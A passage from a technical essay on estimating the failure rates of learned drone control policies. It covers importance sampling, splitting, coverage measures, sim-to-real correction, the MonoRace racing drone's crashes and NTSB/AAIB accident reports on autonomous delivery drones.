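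Ten flights give only a very rough estimate of a policy's failure rate. The learned policy in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), which steers a quadrotor through moving gaps, succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 simulated flights and in eight of ten real ones. The simulated flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.3% in the simulator, and the real flights are consistent with any real failure rate from about 4% to 51%.

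### When the bound applies

The calculation assumes that the test flights come from the operating distribution. *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured failure rates over 500 simulated flights from random orientations and speeds. Some drones started upside down or falling fast and could not recover, which raised the failure rate. An operator whose drones always take off level would need a different sample of starting states.

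The flights must also be independent. Three hundred flights on one afternoon share the same wind and light, so they are closer to one test than to 300. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise.

Finally, the policy must stay the same. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that any change to a system, such as retraining a network, invalidates earlier tests of the whole system. A bound for one policy also does not apply to the method that trained it. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which tests learned mission planners rather than flight controllers, notes that its statements about each training method rest on only three training runs, no matter how many missions each policy plans.

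### A drone that fails in gusts

Suppose a delivery drone has the following failure rates.

| Conditions | Share of operations | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| Gusty | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| All flights | 100% | | 0.299% |

Two thirds of the failures happen in the 1% of flights with gusts. If the developers test only in calm air, the probability that 100 flights all pass is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. If they all pass, the formula gives a bound of 3%, which is correct for calm air but far too low for gusts, where one flight in five fails. More calm flights would tighten the bound but provide no information about failures in gusts.

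Now suppose the developers make 500 calm and 500 gusty test flights. About 100 fail, almost all of them in gusts. The raw share of failures is 10%, more than 30 times the true rate, but the developers can weight each group by its share of operations:

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 0.299\%$$

This recovers the true rate on average, though individual test series scatter around it. The standard error, which measures the scatter, is

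$$\sqrt{0.99^2 \times \frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{500} + 0.01^2 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500}} \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

A sample of 1,000 flights drawn from operations would contain about three failures and have a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Finding 100 failures instead of three therefore barely makes the estimate more precise. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calm flights. The developers expect an average of 0.5 failures in 500 calm flights, so they will most likely see none, but a single failure would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points.

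Dividing 1,000 flights into about 887 calm and 113 gusty gives the most precise estimate, lowering the standard error to 0.11. That suite finds only about 23 failures. The suite that finds 100 gives a less precise estimate but is more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the drone crashes.

A wrong weight can distort the estimated failure rate more than a small sample can. If gusts make up 5% of operations rather than 1%, the failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 20\%$, or about 1.1%. More test flights would not expose this mistake, so the developers would have to look at wind records from the places where the drone will fly.

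### Importance sampling

Operating conditions seldom fall into two neat groups. *Importance sampling* extends the weighting to individual scenarios. Testers draw each scenario $\sigma_i$ from a *proposal distribution* $Q$ that favours dangerous conditions, and then correct for having done so:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(\sigma_i)}{Q(\sigma_i)}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if the flight fails and 0 if it passes, and $P$ is the operating distribution. In the half-and-half suite, a calm flight has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a gusty one 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so one calm failure counts as much as 99 gusty ones. The expected 100 gusty failures and 0.5 calm failures have a weighted total of 100 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98 = 2.99, and dividing by 1,000 flights gives 0.299% again.

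Large weights make the estimate vary widely from one test suite to another. If the suite consisted of 990 gusty flights and ten calm ones, each calm flight would have a weight of 99. In 99% of such suites, no calm flight fails and the estimate is around 0.2%, but in the remaining 1%, one calm failure adds 9.9 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many suites is still correct, but the developers have only one suite to estimate from.

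In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) prevent this by mixing ordinary scenarios into the proposal distribution. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the tests comes from the dangerous region and the rest from the operating distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. They use $\alpha = 0.15$, which gives a limit of 1.18.

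A test of the method used a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and a conventional controller, not a learned policy. The drone had to be above 0.92 m after the first second and stay below 1.5 m for five seconds. In one hundred million simulated flights, it failed about 1.37% of the time. With only a million flights and a one-in-a-million allowed chance of error, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. The improvement is small, partly because the program's map of dangerous starting states missed some of the failures, and partly because ordinary sampling would already find about 13,700 failures in a million flights.

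In principle the improvement could be unlimited. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the ideal proposal distribution, which draws only scenarios that fail, in proportion to how often they occur in operations. In the gust example, two thirds of the flights it draws would be gusty. Every weight would equal the failure rate, so the estimate would have no random error. But a tester would need to know all the failures in advance to construct this distribution, so programs approximate it from the failures they have found.

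Importance sampling is particularly difficult for long flights. If the wind changes at every step, a flight's weight is the product of one ratio per step. With 250 steps and a ratio of 0.9 at each, the weight is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, so the flight hardly affects the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a proposal that depends on the system's current state and can therefore add strong disturbances only where they are likely to cause a failure. Its estimates for four simulated systems were more accurate than those of ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

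*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) needs fewer simulations because it fits a surrogate model to a few runs and does the importance sampling on the surrogate. The surrogate's errors therefore affect the estimated failure rate. Even with a perfect surrogate, the estimate requires an operating distribution. Nobody knows how often the obstacle layouts in Shrinah and colleagues' search occur in use, so its 42% hit rate can't be converted into a failure rate.

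### Splitting a rare failure into steps

*Splitting* doesn't require a proposal distribution. It treats a rare failure as a series of less rare events, each of which brings the drone closer to danger. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to a simulated driving controller. For a drone, the procedure could look like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 flights with random gusts and record the smallest safety margin in each.
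2. Choose a threshold that 100 of the flights fell below, and discard the other 900.
3. Replace each discarded flight with a copy of one of the 100, cut off where it first crossed the threshold, and simulate the rest of the copy with new gusts.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, where the flight breaks the requirement.

If a tenth of the flights at each stage cross the next of four thresholds, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. The estimate takes 1,000 complete simulations and 2,700 partial ones. Running 3,700 ordinary simulations would most likely produce no failures.

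In *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016) applied a closely related method to conflicts between aircraft, with collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft in mind. The method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of ten or more. Splitting works only if chance plays a part during the flight, because otherwise every copy would repeat the original. It also needs a margin that shrinks on the way to a failure, so, like falsification, it works poorly for crashes that come without warning.

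### Combining tests with proofs

Testers can also leave out conditions that a proof already covers. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, splits a requirement by condition and by component, and records which parts rest on proofs, tests or assumptions. In one example, an emergency brake has radar and laser sensors whose accuracy is guaranteed in certain conditions. A proof covers those conditions, so testers can concentrate on the others. In this example and another with a drone, combining proofs with tests gave a stronger probability bound than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

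In the gust example, suppose the developers had a better policy and a proof that it never fails in calm air. If it then passed 300 gusty flights, its failure rate in gusts would be at most 1%, and its overall failure rate at most 0.01%. Establishing the same overall limit with flights drawn from operations would take about 30,000 flights. The size of this reduction depends on the share of flights that are gusty. If that share were 5% instead of 1%, the overall limit would rise to 0.05%.

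### What coverage measures count

A *coverage measure* describes how much the tests have reached, not how often the drone failed in them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the main types. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates. State coverage divides the possible states into sections and counts the sections that at least one test has visited. Other measures count pairs of states and commands, or combinations of state variables.

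The choice of measure determines how hard full coverage is to reach. If each of twelve state variables is divided into ten sections, the tests must visit 120 sections to cover each variable separately, 6,600 combinations of sections to cover every pair of variables, and a trillion to cover all twelve together.

In the gust example, a tester who divides the conditions into calm and gusty reaches full coverage with two flights. The drone fails in a fifth of gusty flights, but there is still an 80% chance that both test flights pass. Full coverage therefore shows that the tester tried each condition, but it isn't evidence that failures are rare.

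Neuron coverage has been a poor predictor of failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that none of several coverage measures correlated consistently, across networks and datasets, with the number of faults a set of test inputs revealed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks retrained on examples that raised coverage became no more robust than networks retrained on examples that left coverage unchanged.

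There is less evidence about learned policies. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes an experiment in which two networks learned to drive a simulated car up a hill, and higher neuron coverage was associated with lower reward. One explanation is that a policy activates the most neurons while it is still exploring, before it has learned to do the task well. Two networks on one toy problem are weak evidence about drones, but they give no reason to expect neuron coverage to be a better indicator of performance for drones.

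Measuring which situations the tests covered is more useful, because it reveals gaps. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) divided driving situations into 216 cells. A generator that ran only maps with a new kind of situation filled about 80% of the cells, while random generation filled 36% with the same computing effort. For the drone, a count like this would show that 100 calm flights left gusts untested.

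### Retraining on the tests

Suppose the developers add the failed gusty flights to the training scenarios and retrain until the policy passes all 1,000 tests. With no failures in the 500 gusty flights, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 0.6% in gusts. But the policy may have learned to handle mainly those particular gusts. If its failure rate in new gusts has only halved, to 10%, about 50 of 500 new gusty flights would fail. The old suite can still show whether a known fault has come back, but it no longer measures how often the policy fails in new gusts.

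New test flights for every version don't fully solve the problem. If 20 successive versions of a policy each have a failure rate of 1% and each gets 299 new flights, any one version has a 5% chance of passing all its flights, but the chance that at least one version does is about 64%. If the developers approve that version, their claim of "less than 1% at 95% confidence" is wrong. They could limit the total chance of error to 5% by allowing a 0.25% chance of error for each version, which takes 597 flights per version instead of 299.

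Restarting the count after each failure is worse still. A drone that fails on 1% of its flights will eventually pass 299 in a row, on average after about 1,900 flights. Testers who want to check results as they go and stop at any time need a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously, at every possible stopping time. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) constructs one that also uses simulated results to reduce the number of real robot runs, and demonstrates it on synthetic data.

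In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, the test cases come from random seeds that no training run used, every policy faces the same cases, and the claims to be tested were fixed before training. The paper also distinguishes an observed rate below 5% from an upper bound below 5%, and counts only the second as evidence that a policy meets the requirement. A policy with a true rate of 3–4% will usually fail to reach that standard, and the result is then inconclusive.

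It is possible to get a valid bound from the training scenarios themselves, at a price. A *PAC-Bayes* bound applies to a policy that the drone draws at random from a learned distribution of policies. In its usual form it is

$$C \le \hat C + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $C$ is the failure rate in new environments, $\hat C$ the failure rate in the $N$ training environments, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. $D$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from one chosen in advance, so it penalizes a policy for fitting its training environments too closely. With 4,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is at least 3.4 percentage points even if $D$ is zero. The method therefore can't show that failures are rare without far more environments.

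*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) trained a depth-camera policy for a drone in 4,000 simulated obstacle courses and guaranteed success in 78.45% of new ones. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) raised the figure for a similar task to 83.24%, using 4,480 environments and others from a generative model. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) guaranteed 88.6% for a simpler obstacle avoidance policy, and a real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Those flights are consistent with the guarantee but support it only weakly, because they are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

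All of these guarantees assume that the new environments resemble the old ones. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021), a policy for a ground vehicle had a guaranteed failure rate of at most 16.66%, but its estimated failure rate was 17.38% under disturbances left out of its training.

### Adding simulated flights to real ones

Real flights are expensive, and simulated ones may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run $n$ scenarios both in reality and in the simulator, and $N$ others only in the simulator. With $Y$ for the real result and $S$ for the simulated one, the estimate is

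$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j$$

Suppose the drone fails in 15% of 10,000 simulated gusty flights. The developers repeat 40 other simulated flights in real gusts, and eight fail in reality but six in the simulator. The real failure rate for those 40 flights is 2/40, or 5 percentage points, higher than the simulated rate. Adding this correction to the original 15% gives an estimated failure rate of 20%.

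The precision of the estimate depends on whether the same flights fail in simulation and in reality. If the six simulated failures are among the eight real ones, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the 40 real flights alone. If the six and the eight are entirely different flights, the standard error is 9.3 points, and the developers would get a more precise estimate by using only the real flights.

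Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with robot arms that pick up objects. They used 60 real trials for each estimate and measured the correlation between real and simulated scores.

| Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | More than 25% |
| 0.59 | More than 20% |
| −0.05 | None |

In the first case, 700 additional simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would have narrowed it little further, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the testers can measure the simulator's bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robot manipulation in Gaussian splat scenes, allows for this by assigning about 90% of the accepted chance of error to the bias correction and the rest to the simulated average.

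Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a factor that depends on how well they predict the real ones. A useless simulator then gets a factor near zero and does little harm. With the best factor, $n$ paired trials and $k$ additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. In their experiments with cars and four-legged robots, this method needed markedly fewer real samples for the same precision. For a drone, *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.652 between simulated and real position errors in circular flight. With unlimited simulations, this would make 40 real flights worth about 70. Crashes may correlate less well than position errors. Testers also have to estimate the best factor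 from the same few trials, and in Badithela and colleagues' tests, confidence intervals of this type sometimes missed the true value more often than they should.

None of these methods can correct for a failure that never occurs in the real sample. Suppose the simulator leaves out an effect that causes a crash in 1% of real flights, such as foliage blown around by the propellers. There is a 55% chance that sixty real flights would include no such crash, and even a million simulated flights would not reveal it.

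### Adversarial or representative tests

Advocates of adversarial testing point out that most flights in a random sample don't help developers find faults. A developer may need tens of thousands of random flights to see a single rare crash, and can't fix a fault without seeing it.

The case for representative testing is that it is informative even when no test fails. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes the underlying idea from software engineering of choosing tests according to an operational profile. Tests chosen this way tend to reveal the faults that users would meet most often, and their results support an estimate of reliability. Pranger and colleagues criticize tests that only seek failures because they have no proper notion of coverage and so provide no assurance when the policy passes.

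Weng and colleagues show that it is hard even to tell which of two adversarial tests is tougher. They simulated a car running conventional driving software as it drove behind another vehicle, which used one of five strategies, and they ran each strategy 1,000 times.

| Behaviour of the vehicle ahead | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop | 5.1% |
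| Changes lanes by a fixed script, then brakes | 16.4% |
| Predicts the car's path and gets in its way | 22.0% |
| Follows a network trained to cause collisions | 40.7% |

The trained network caused the most collisions, but in 7% of the starting states the car was safe against the network and unsafe against the fixed script. In one of these cases, the network cut in too early and the car had time to brake, while the script waited longer and caused a collision. Weng and colleagues therefore call one test more aggressive than another only if every starting state that is safe against the first is also safe against the second. By this definition, neither the network nor the script is more aggressive than the other.

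Stronger disturbances aren't always harder to handle either. One learned controller for a simulated two-legged robot stayed upright when pushed sideways with 20 newtons but fell over at 10. A drone may likewise pass in strong gusts and fail in weaker ones, so testers cannot assume that a test in the strongest wind covers all weaker winds.

Weng and colleagues also prove that no order of testing is better than any other when averaged over every conceivable system, with all systems equally likely. Under that assumption, a scenario that is dangerous for one system is harmless for another. Real drones have more in common than randomly chosen systems would, since they obey the same physics and many have similar sensors. Weng and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to the cars they tested, but it explains why scenarios that were difficult for one policy may be easy for another.

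An adversarial test can show that a policy can fail and how, which its developers need to know while they can still change it. Only tests with known weights can show how often it will fail for a particular operator. In the gust example, an adversarial search would quickly find the weakness in gusts, but its results would not show whether an operator's failure rate was 0.3% or 1.1%. Developers who don't know where their drone will fly can report its failure rates in calm air and in gusts separately. An operator on a windy coast, where gusts affect 10% of flights, could then calculate a failure rate of about 2.1% without repeating the tests.

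## What real flights show about results from simulation

Only real flights can show whether a failure rate calculated in simulation also applies to the aircraft, and few teams publish data from enough flights to make the comparison. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most useful records, describing a racing drone and its crashes.

### The policy that won in Abu Dhabi

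MonoRace, developed at Delft University of Technology, won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The race was two laps through 11 square gates with 1.5 m openings, in an indoor hall without motion capture. The drone weighs 966 g and carries one camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes.

One neural network marks the gates in each image. Conventional software calculates the drone's position from the corners of the gates, and a filter combines this position with the IMU readings. The policy is a second, much smaller network with three layers of 64 neurons. It receives 24 numbers, including the drone's estimated position and velocity relative to the next gate, and sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in simulation with PPO.

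The drone flew the course in 16.56 seconds, faster than any other team's drone or any human pilot, and reached 28 m/s. It also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. The published results list no finishing time for either racer in the final, so winning a race is weak evidence of reliability.

### Similar success rates for different reasons

The team used six versions of the policy at the competition, named after their fastest times in seconds. The faster versions were generally less reliable. M23, the most reliable, succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights, or 88.4%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate is 75% to 96%, but this treats the flights as a random sample, which they were not. Choosing the most reliable of six versions after the fact also somewhat inflates the figure. However, Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or to work still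 in progress, so a finished version might do better.

They also flew each version 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter of the aircraft by up to 30%.

| Version | Simulated flights | Real flights | 95% interval for real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| M23 | About 90% successful | 38 of 43 successful | 75% to 96% |
| M17 | About 90% successful | 5 of 7 successful | 29% to 96% |

The real results are consistent with the simulated ones, but this doesn't mean that the simulator predicted the crashes. In the simulator, the policy received the drone's exact state and flew an aircraft whose motors, drag or inertia might be far from normal. In the hall, the aircraft was much closer to normal, but its estimated state was sometimes wrong. The simulator therefore probably overstated the problems with the aircraft and understated those with the sensors, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled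 out for M23.

The simulator may also have counted some safe flights as crashes. It treated the drone as a single point and, while training M23, used gates with an opening of 0.40 m, so a simulated drone hit the gate if it passed more than 0.20 m to one side of the centre. The real opening extended 0.75 m to each side, which left room for the drone's width and for errors in its estimated position. If the 100 test flights used the same narrow gates, a flight counted as a crash in simulation might have cleared the real gate.

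Bahnam and colleagues found that real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but that simulated crash rates were less informative because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the position estimated from images. Completion time depends mostly on thrust and drag, which the simulator did model. A brief half-metre error in the estimated position can make the drone hit a gate, but it hardly changes the time of a flight that finishes.

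The flights also provide good evidence for domain randomization. During the fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds differed considerably from the simulator's standard values, sometimes by more than 30%, yet the drone stayed stable. But the 100 simulated tests used a variation of 30%, while training had used 40% or more for most parameters, so the tests contained little that was new to the policies.

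### Crashes that began in the sensors

Both of M17's crashes began when the accelerometers exceeded their 16 g measurement limit. The drone's thrust reached 7 g, and frame vibration pushed the readings past the limit, mainly in a manoeuvre where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through a lower one. The readings then became erratic, the estimated position drifted from the true one, and the policy steered by the wrong position.

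The team added a check that compares the accelerometer readings with the acceleration expected from the motor speeds. If they differ too much, the filter uses the expected value instead. M17 succeeded in two of four flights without this correction and in all three flights with it. Three successes prove little, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Even if the correction had no effect, both crashes would have fallen among the four uncorrected flights 29% of the time:

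$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{3}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The flight logs are better evidence. When the team ran the corrected filter on data from a crash, its position estimates followed the drone's actual path into the gate, while the original filter's estimates did not.

The camera caused other crashes. Its long cables bent under high thrust and touched electronic parts that caused interference. In ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. One of these flights ended when the camera failed completely. In another, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next. The drone still completed the course in a flight with half of the images corrupted, because the software rejected gate corners that did not fit the expected position.

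These faults are hard to simulate because they depend on how the parts are mounted. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a simulation study of conventional guidance for another drone, also reports that its simulated sensors do not fully reproduce the effects of vibration, temperature, installation or electromagnetic interference.

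### Safety tests in the same simulator

Like the swaying foliage described earlier, the overloaded accelerometers that caused both of M17's crashes would not have shown up in any number of flights in MonoRace's training simulator. A search for failures could not have found the problem with the camera cables either.

Tests in such a simulator could also rank policies wrongly, because a policy's behaviour affects how well the sensors work. M17 and M23 did about equally well in simulation, but a faster policy tends to use more thrust, which causes more vibration and bends the cables more.

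Developers can reduce this problem by adding realistic errors to the simulated state. They would have to measure those errors at the speeds the policy will fly, because a gentle flight would not overload the accelerometers. Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots, used a correction of this kind in 2022. According to Bahnam and colleagues, its designers used motion capture to train a model of the errors in its observations. The competition in Abu Dhabi allowed no motion capture, so the Delft team compared where the gates appeared in each image with where they should have appeared given the drone's estimated position.

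Even with the errors measured, Swift lost 10 of its 25 races against three human champions, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023. Four of the losses involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. MonoRace could not detect other aircraft, and in a separate race with four autonomous drones it flew into a slower drone that it was about to lap. This kind of collision cannot occur in a simulator with only one drone on the course.

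### Repeating simulated failures with real drones

Another way to check a simulator is to try to reproduce simulated failures with a real aircraft. Two drone studies have done this, although neither tested a learned control policy.

*GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) evaluated software that lands a drone on a printed marker. The most advanced of the three systems it tested uses a neural network to detect the marker and a conventional planner to avoid obstacles. An evolutionary search chose the weather, the position of the marker and the starting positions of people, dogs and birds. A network trained by reinforcement learning then moved the people and animals during the landing. A test counted as a failure if the drone hit something or landed more than 1.5 m from the centre of the marker. On two simulated sites, 20.6% and 17.1% of the tests generated this way failed, compared with 9.4%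 and 8.5% of random tests.

The group sorted the failures into five types and reproduced four of them with real equipment:

- The drone mistook something else for the marker. In the real test, this was a person in a black hoodie.
- The drone lost the marker when a branch partly covered it.
- A low moving object did not show up in the depth data. The group used a ball in place of the simulated dog.
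- The planner stopped with an error when an object moved quickly underneath the drone. The group used a chair.

The group did not try the fifth type, a collision with branches, because it was too dangerous. It therefore reproduced all four types it attempted, out of five overall. These are types of failure, not individual scenarios, and the group does not report how many attempts each one took. In the collision tests, the drone hovered and the group recorded only the path the software planned. The results show that real sensors can cause the same software errors, but not how often those errors would lead to a crash. The real tests also revealed problems that the simulator lacked, including lens stains, glare and poor network connections.

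*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) reports individual faults in the conventional mission software of a search-and-rescue drone that runs on PX4. The group's program, SaFUZZ, changed flight modes at different moments and added disturbances such as wind and satellite noise. It ran 11,160 simulated tests, of which 77 failed. The group reduced these to 11 distinct failures, three of which were false alarms caused by mistakes in the rules for judging a test. The drone's developers had found only one of the other eight during 18 months of ordinary development and testing.

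They tested six of those eight faults on a real six-rotor drone and reproduced four (67%). In one of these flights, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. Because they tested only six faults, the 95% confidence interval for the reproduction rate is wide, from 22% to 96%.

Both faults that did not recur in real flights involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. After reaching the boundary, the simulated drone ignored or delayed the pilot's command, while the real one obeyed. Such false alarms waste developers' time, but they are less dangerous than real faults that a simulator misses, as MonoRace's did.

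Neither study could measure how many real faults the simulator missed, because both groups set out to repeat scenarios that had already failed in simulation. Suppose 40 of 1,000 scenarios fail in simulation, and 32 of those (80%) also fail in reality. If 5% of the other 960 would fail in reality too, the simulator has missed 48 real failures. Repeating only the 40 simulated failures would give an encouraging 80% and reveal none of the 48. If testers flew 60 randomly chosen scenarios that had passed in simulation, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fail.

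### Accidents whose causes lay outside the policy

Accident investigations cover conditions that developers did not choose. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigate drone accidents. Their recent reports on autonomous drones mostly describe faults in sensors, software or other equipment. None of the reports below identifies a learned control policy as a cause.

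Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) gives Bloomberg's account of the NTSB documents. The drones were flying in light rain when their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, gave false readings. The software registered the drones as landed and switched off the propellers at heights of 217 and 183 feet. A recent software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* copies the official cause, which is also a wrong altitude indication from a software update. Neither account mentions a learned component.

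The previous model also had two switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground, and it needed two of its three sensors to agree that it had landed. People familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that this design might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than the earlier model.

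A delivery drone called the Orca crashed near a hospital in Coventry in March 2025, on its sixth flight in a row. The AAIB (2025) blamed a software bug combined with a hand controller that a second pilot had left in the "disarm" position. When the drone came within range of that controller, its motors lost power, its parachute was disabled, and it fell from 60 m. The accident therefore resulted from the handover between pilots and a fault in conventional software. In comments that appear to be about the same accident, CHIRP, a UK aviation safety programme, suggested that the manufacturer do more regression testing, which checks that software changes have not introduced new faults.

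Two other British accidents in the same month had causes that did not involve a learned policy. In Durham, one drone in a display of 540 climbed out of its permitted area and landed 50 m beyond the safety zone. According to the AAIB, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong estimates of position and altitude. Vibration had also corrupted MonoRace's estimated position, although the drones and their controllers were very different. At Aberporth in Wales, the AAIB reports, the accident probably began when a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, failed.

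In December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone flew out of its test area on Salisbury Plain, and the operator deliberately ended the flight. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) traces the loss of control to a faulty navigation module that the operator had built and was testing. The AAIB says the operator has since added a way to switch to other navigation sources. The published accounts describe a navigation fault, not an error by a learned policy.

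These accidents are too few and too varied to show which causes are most common. They do show that testing the policy alone is not enough, because no policy can keep a drone in the air after other software switches off its motors.

### Collisions with obstacles

Accidents involving obstacles are more relevant to learned navigation, but their records contain less information about the software. In February 2025, Amazon tested how an MK30 would find a safe place to land when something interrupted a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. After coming to rest, it unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate and crashed.

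The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It does not say whether the drone failed to detect the cart or detected it and descended anyway, and it does not mention a learned component. The test combined a hazard above the drone with one below, so testing each hazard separately could have missed the problem.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the NTSB's factual report, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstacles at 6:58 that morning. A construction crew raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the drone struck it at 9:49. The next check was due at about midday.

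The second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first had stopped recording data, according to NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The factual reports don't state a cause, what the drones' sensors detected, or whether any learned component was in use, so the accident isn't evidence for or against learned policies. It does show that operating conditions can change within an hour, as when a crane appears on a route that was clear in the morning.

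### What the public records leave out

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of flights as well as the number of accidents. The five MK30 crashes described here would be one crash in 2,000 flights if the fleet had made 10,000 flights, but one in 200,000 if it had made a million. Three of the five happened during tests, which Amazon says are meant to push the aircraft to its limits, so a useful rate would need separate flight totals for tests and deliveries. The February report gives the damaged aircraft's flight time, 75.2 hours, but not the fleet's.

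Flight totals would also have to be broken down by software version. An update contributed to the two crashes in December 2024, so flights without it were not evidence that the new version was safe. Amazon then changed the altitude system again, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes in March 2025.

Crashes of drones with the same software are not independent either. The same rain affected both drones in Oregon, and the same crane stood in the path of both drones in Arizona. If an operator runs a hundred identical drones, one unforeseen condition could bring down several of them on the same day.

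The accident count can be incomplete. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB declined to investigate after an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, although the FAA examined the incident. For some less serious accidents, the AAIB (2026) publishes short entries based wholly or largely on what the person in command of the aircraft reported, and warns that it can't guarantee their accuracy. Missing flight data can also leave an accident's cause uncertain. The drone that crashed at Aberporth recorded the commands sent to its servos but apparently not the servos' actual positions.

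Near misses would be especially useful because they show how much clearance drones usually have, not just when they have none. In Tolleson, the planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. A drone flying directly over the crane at the planned height would have cleared it by about 1 m. That flight would have violated the 1.5 m clearance requirement used in the earlier examples but would not appear in any accident record.

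## Backup controllers and the evidence aviation authorities ask for

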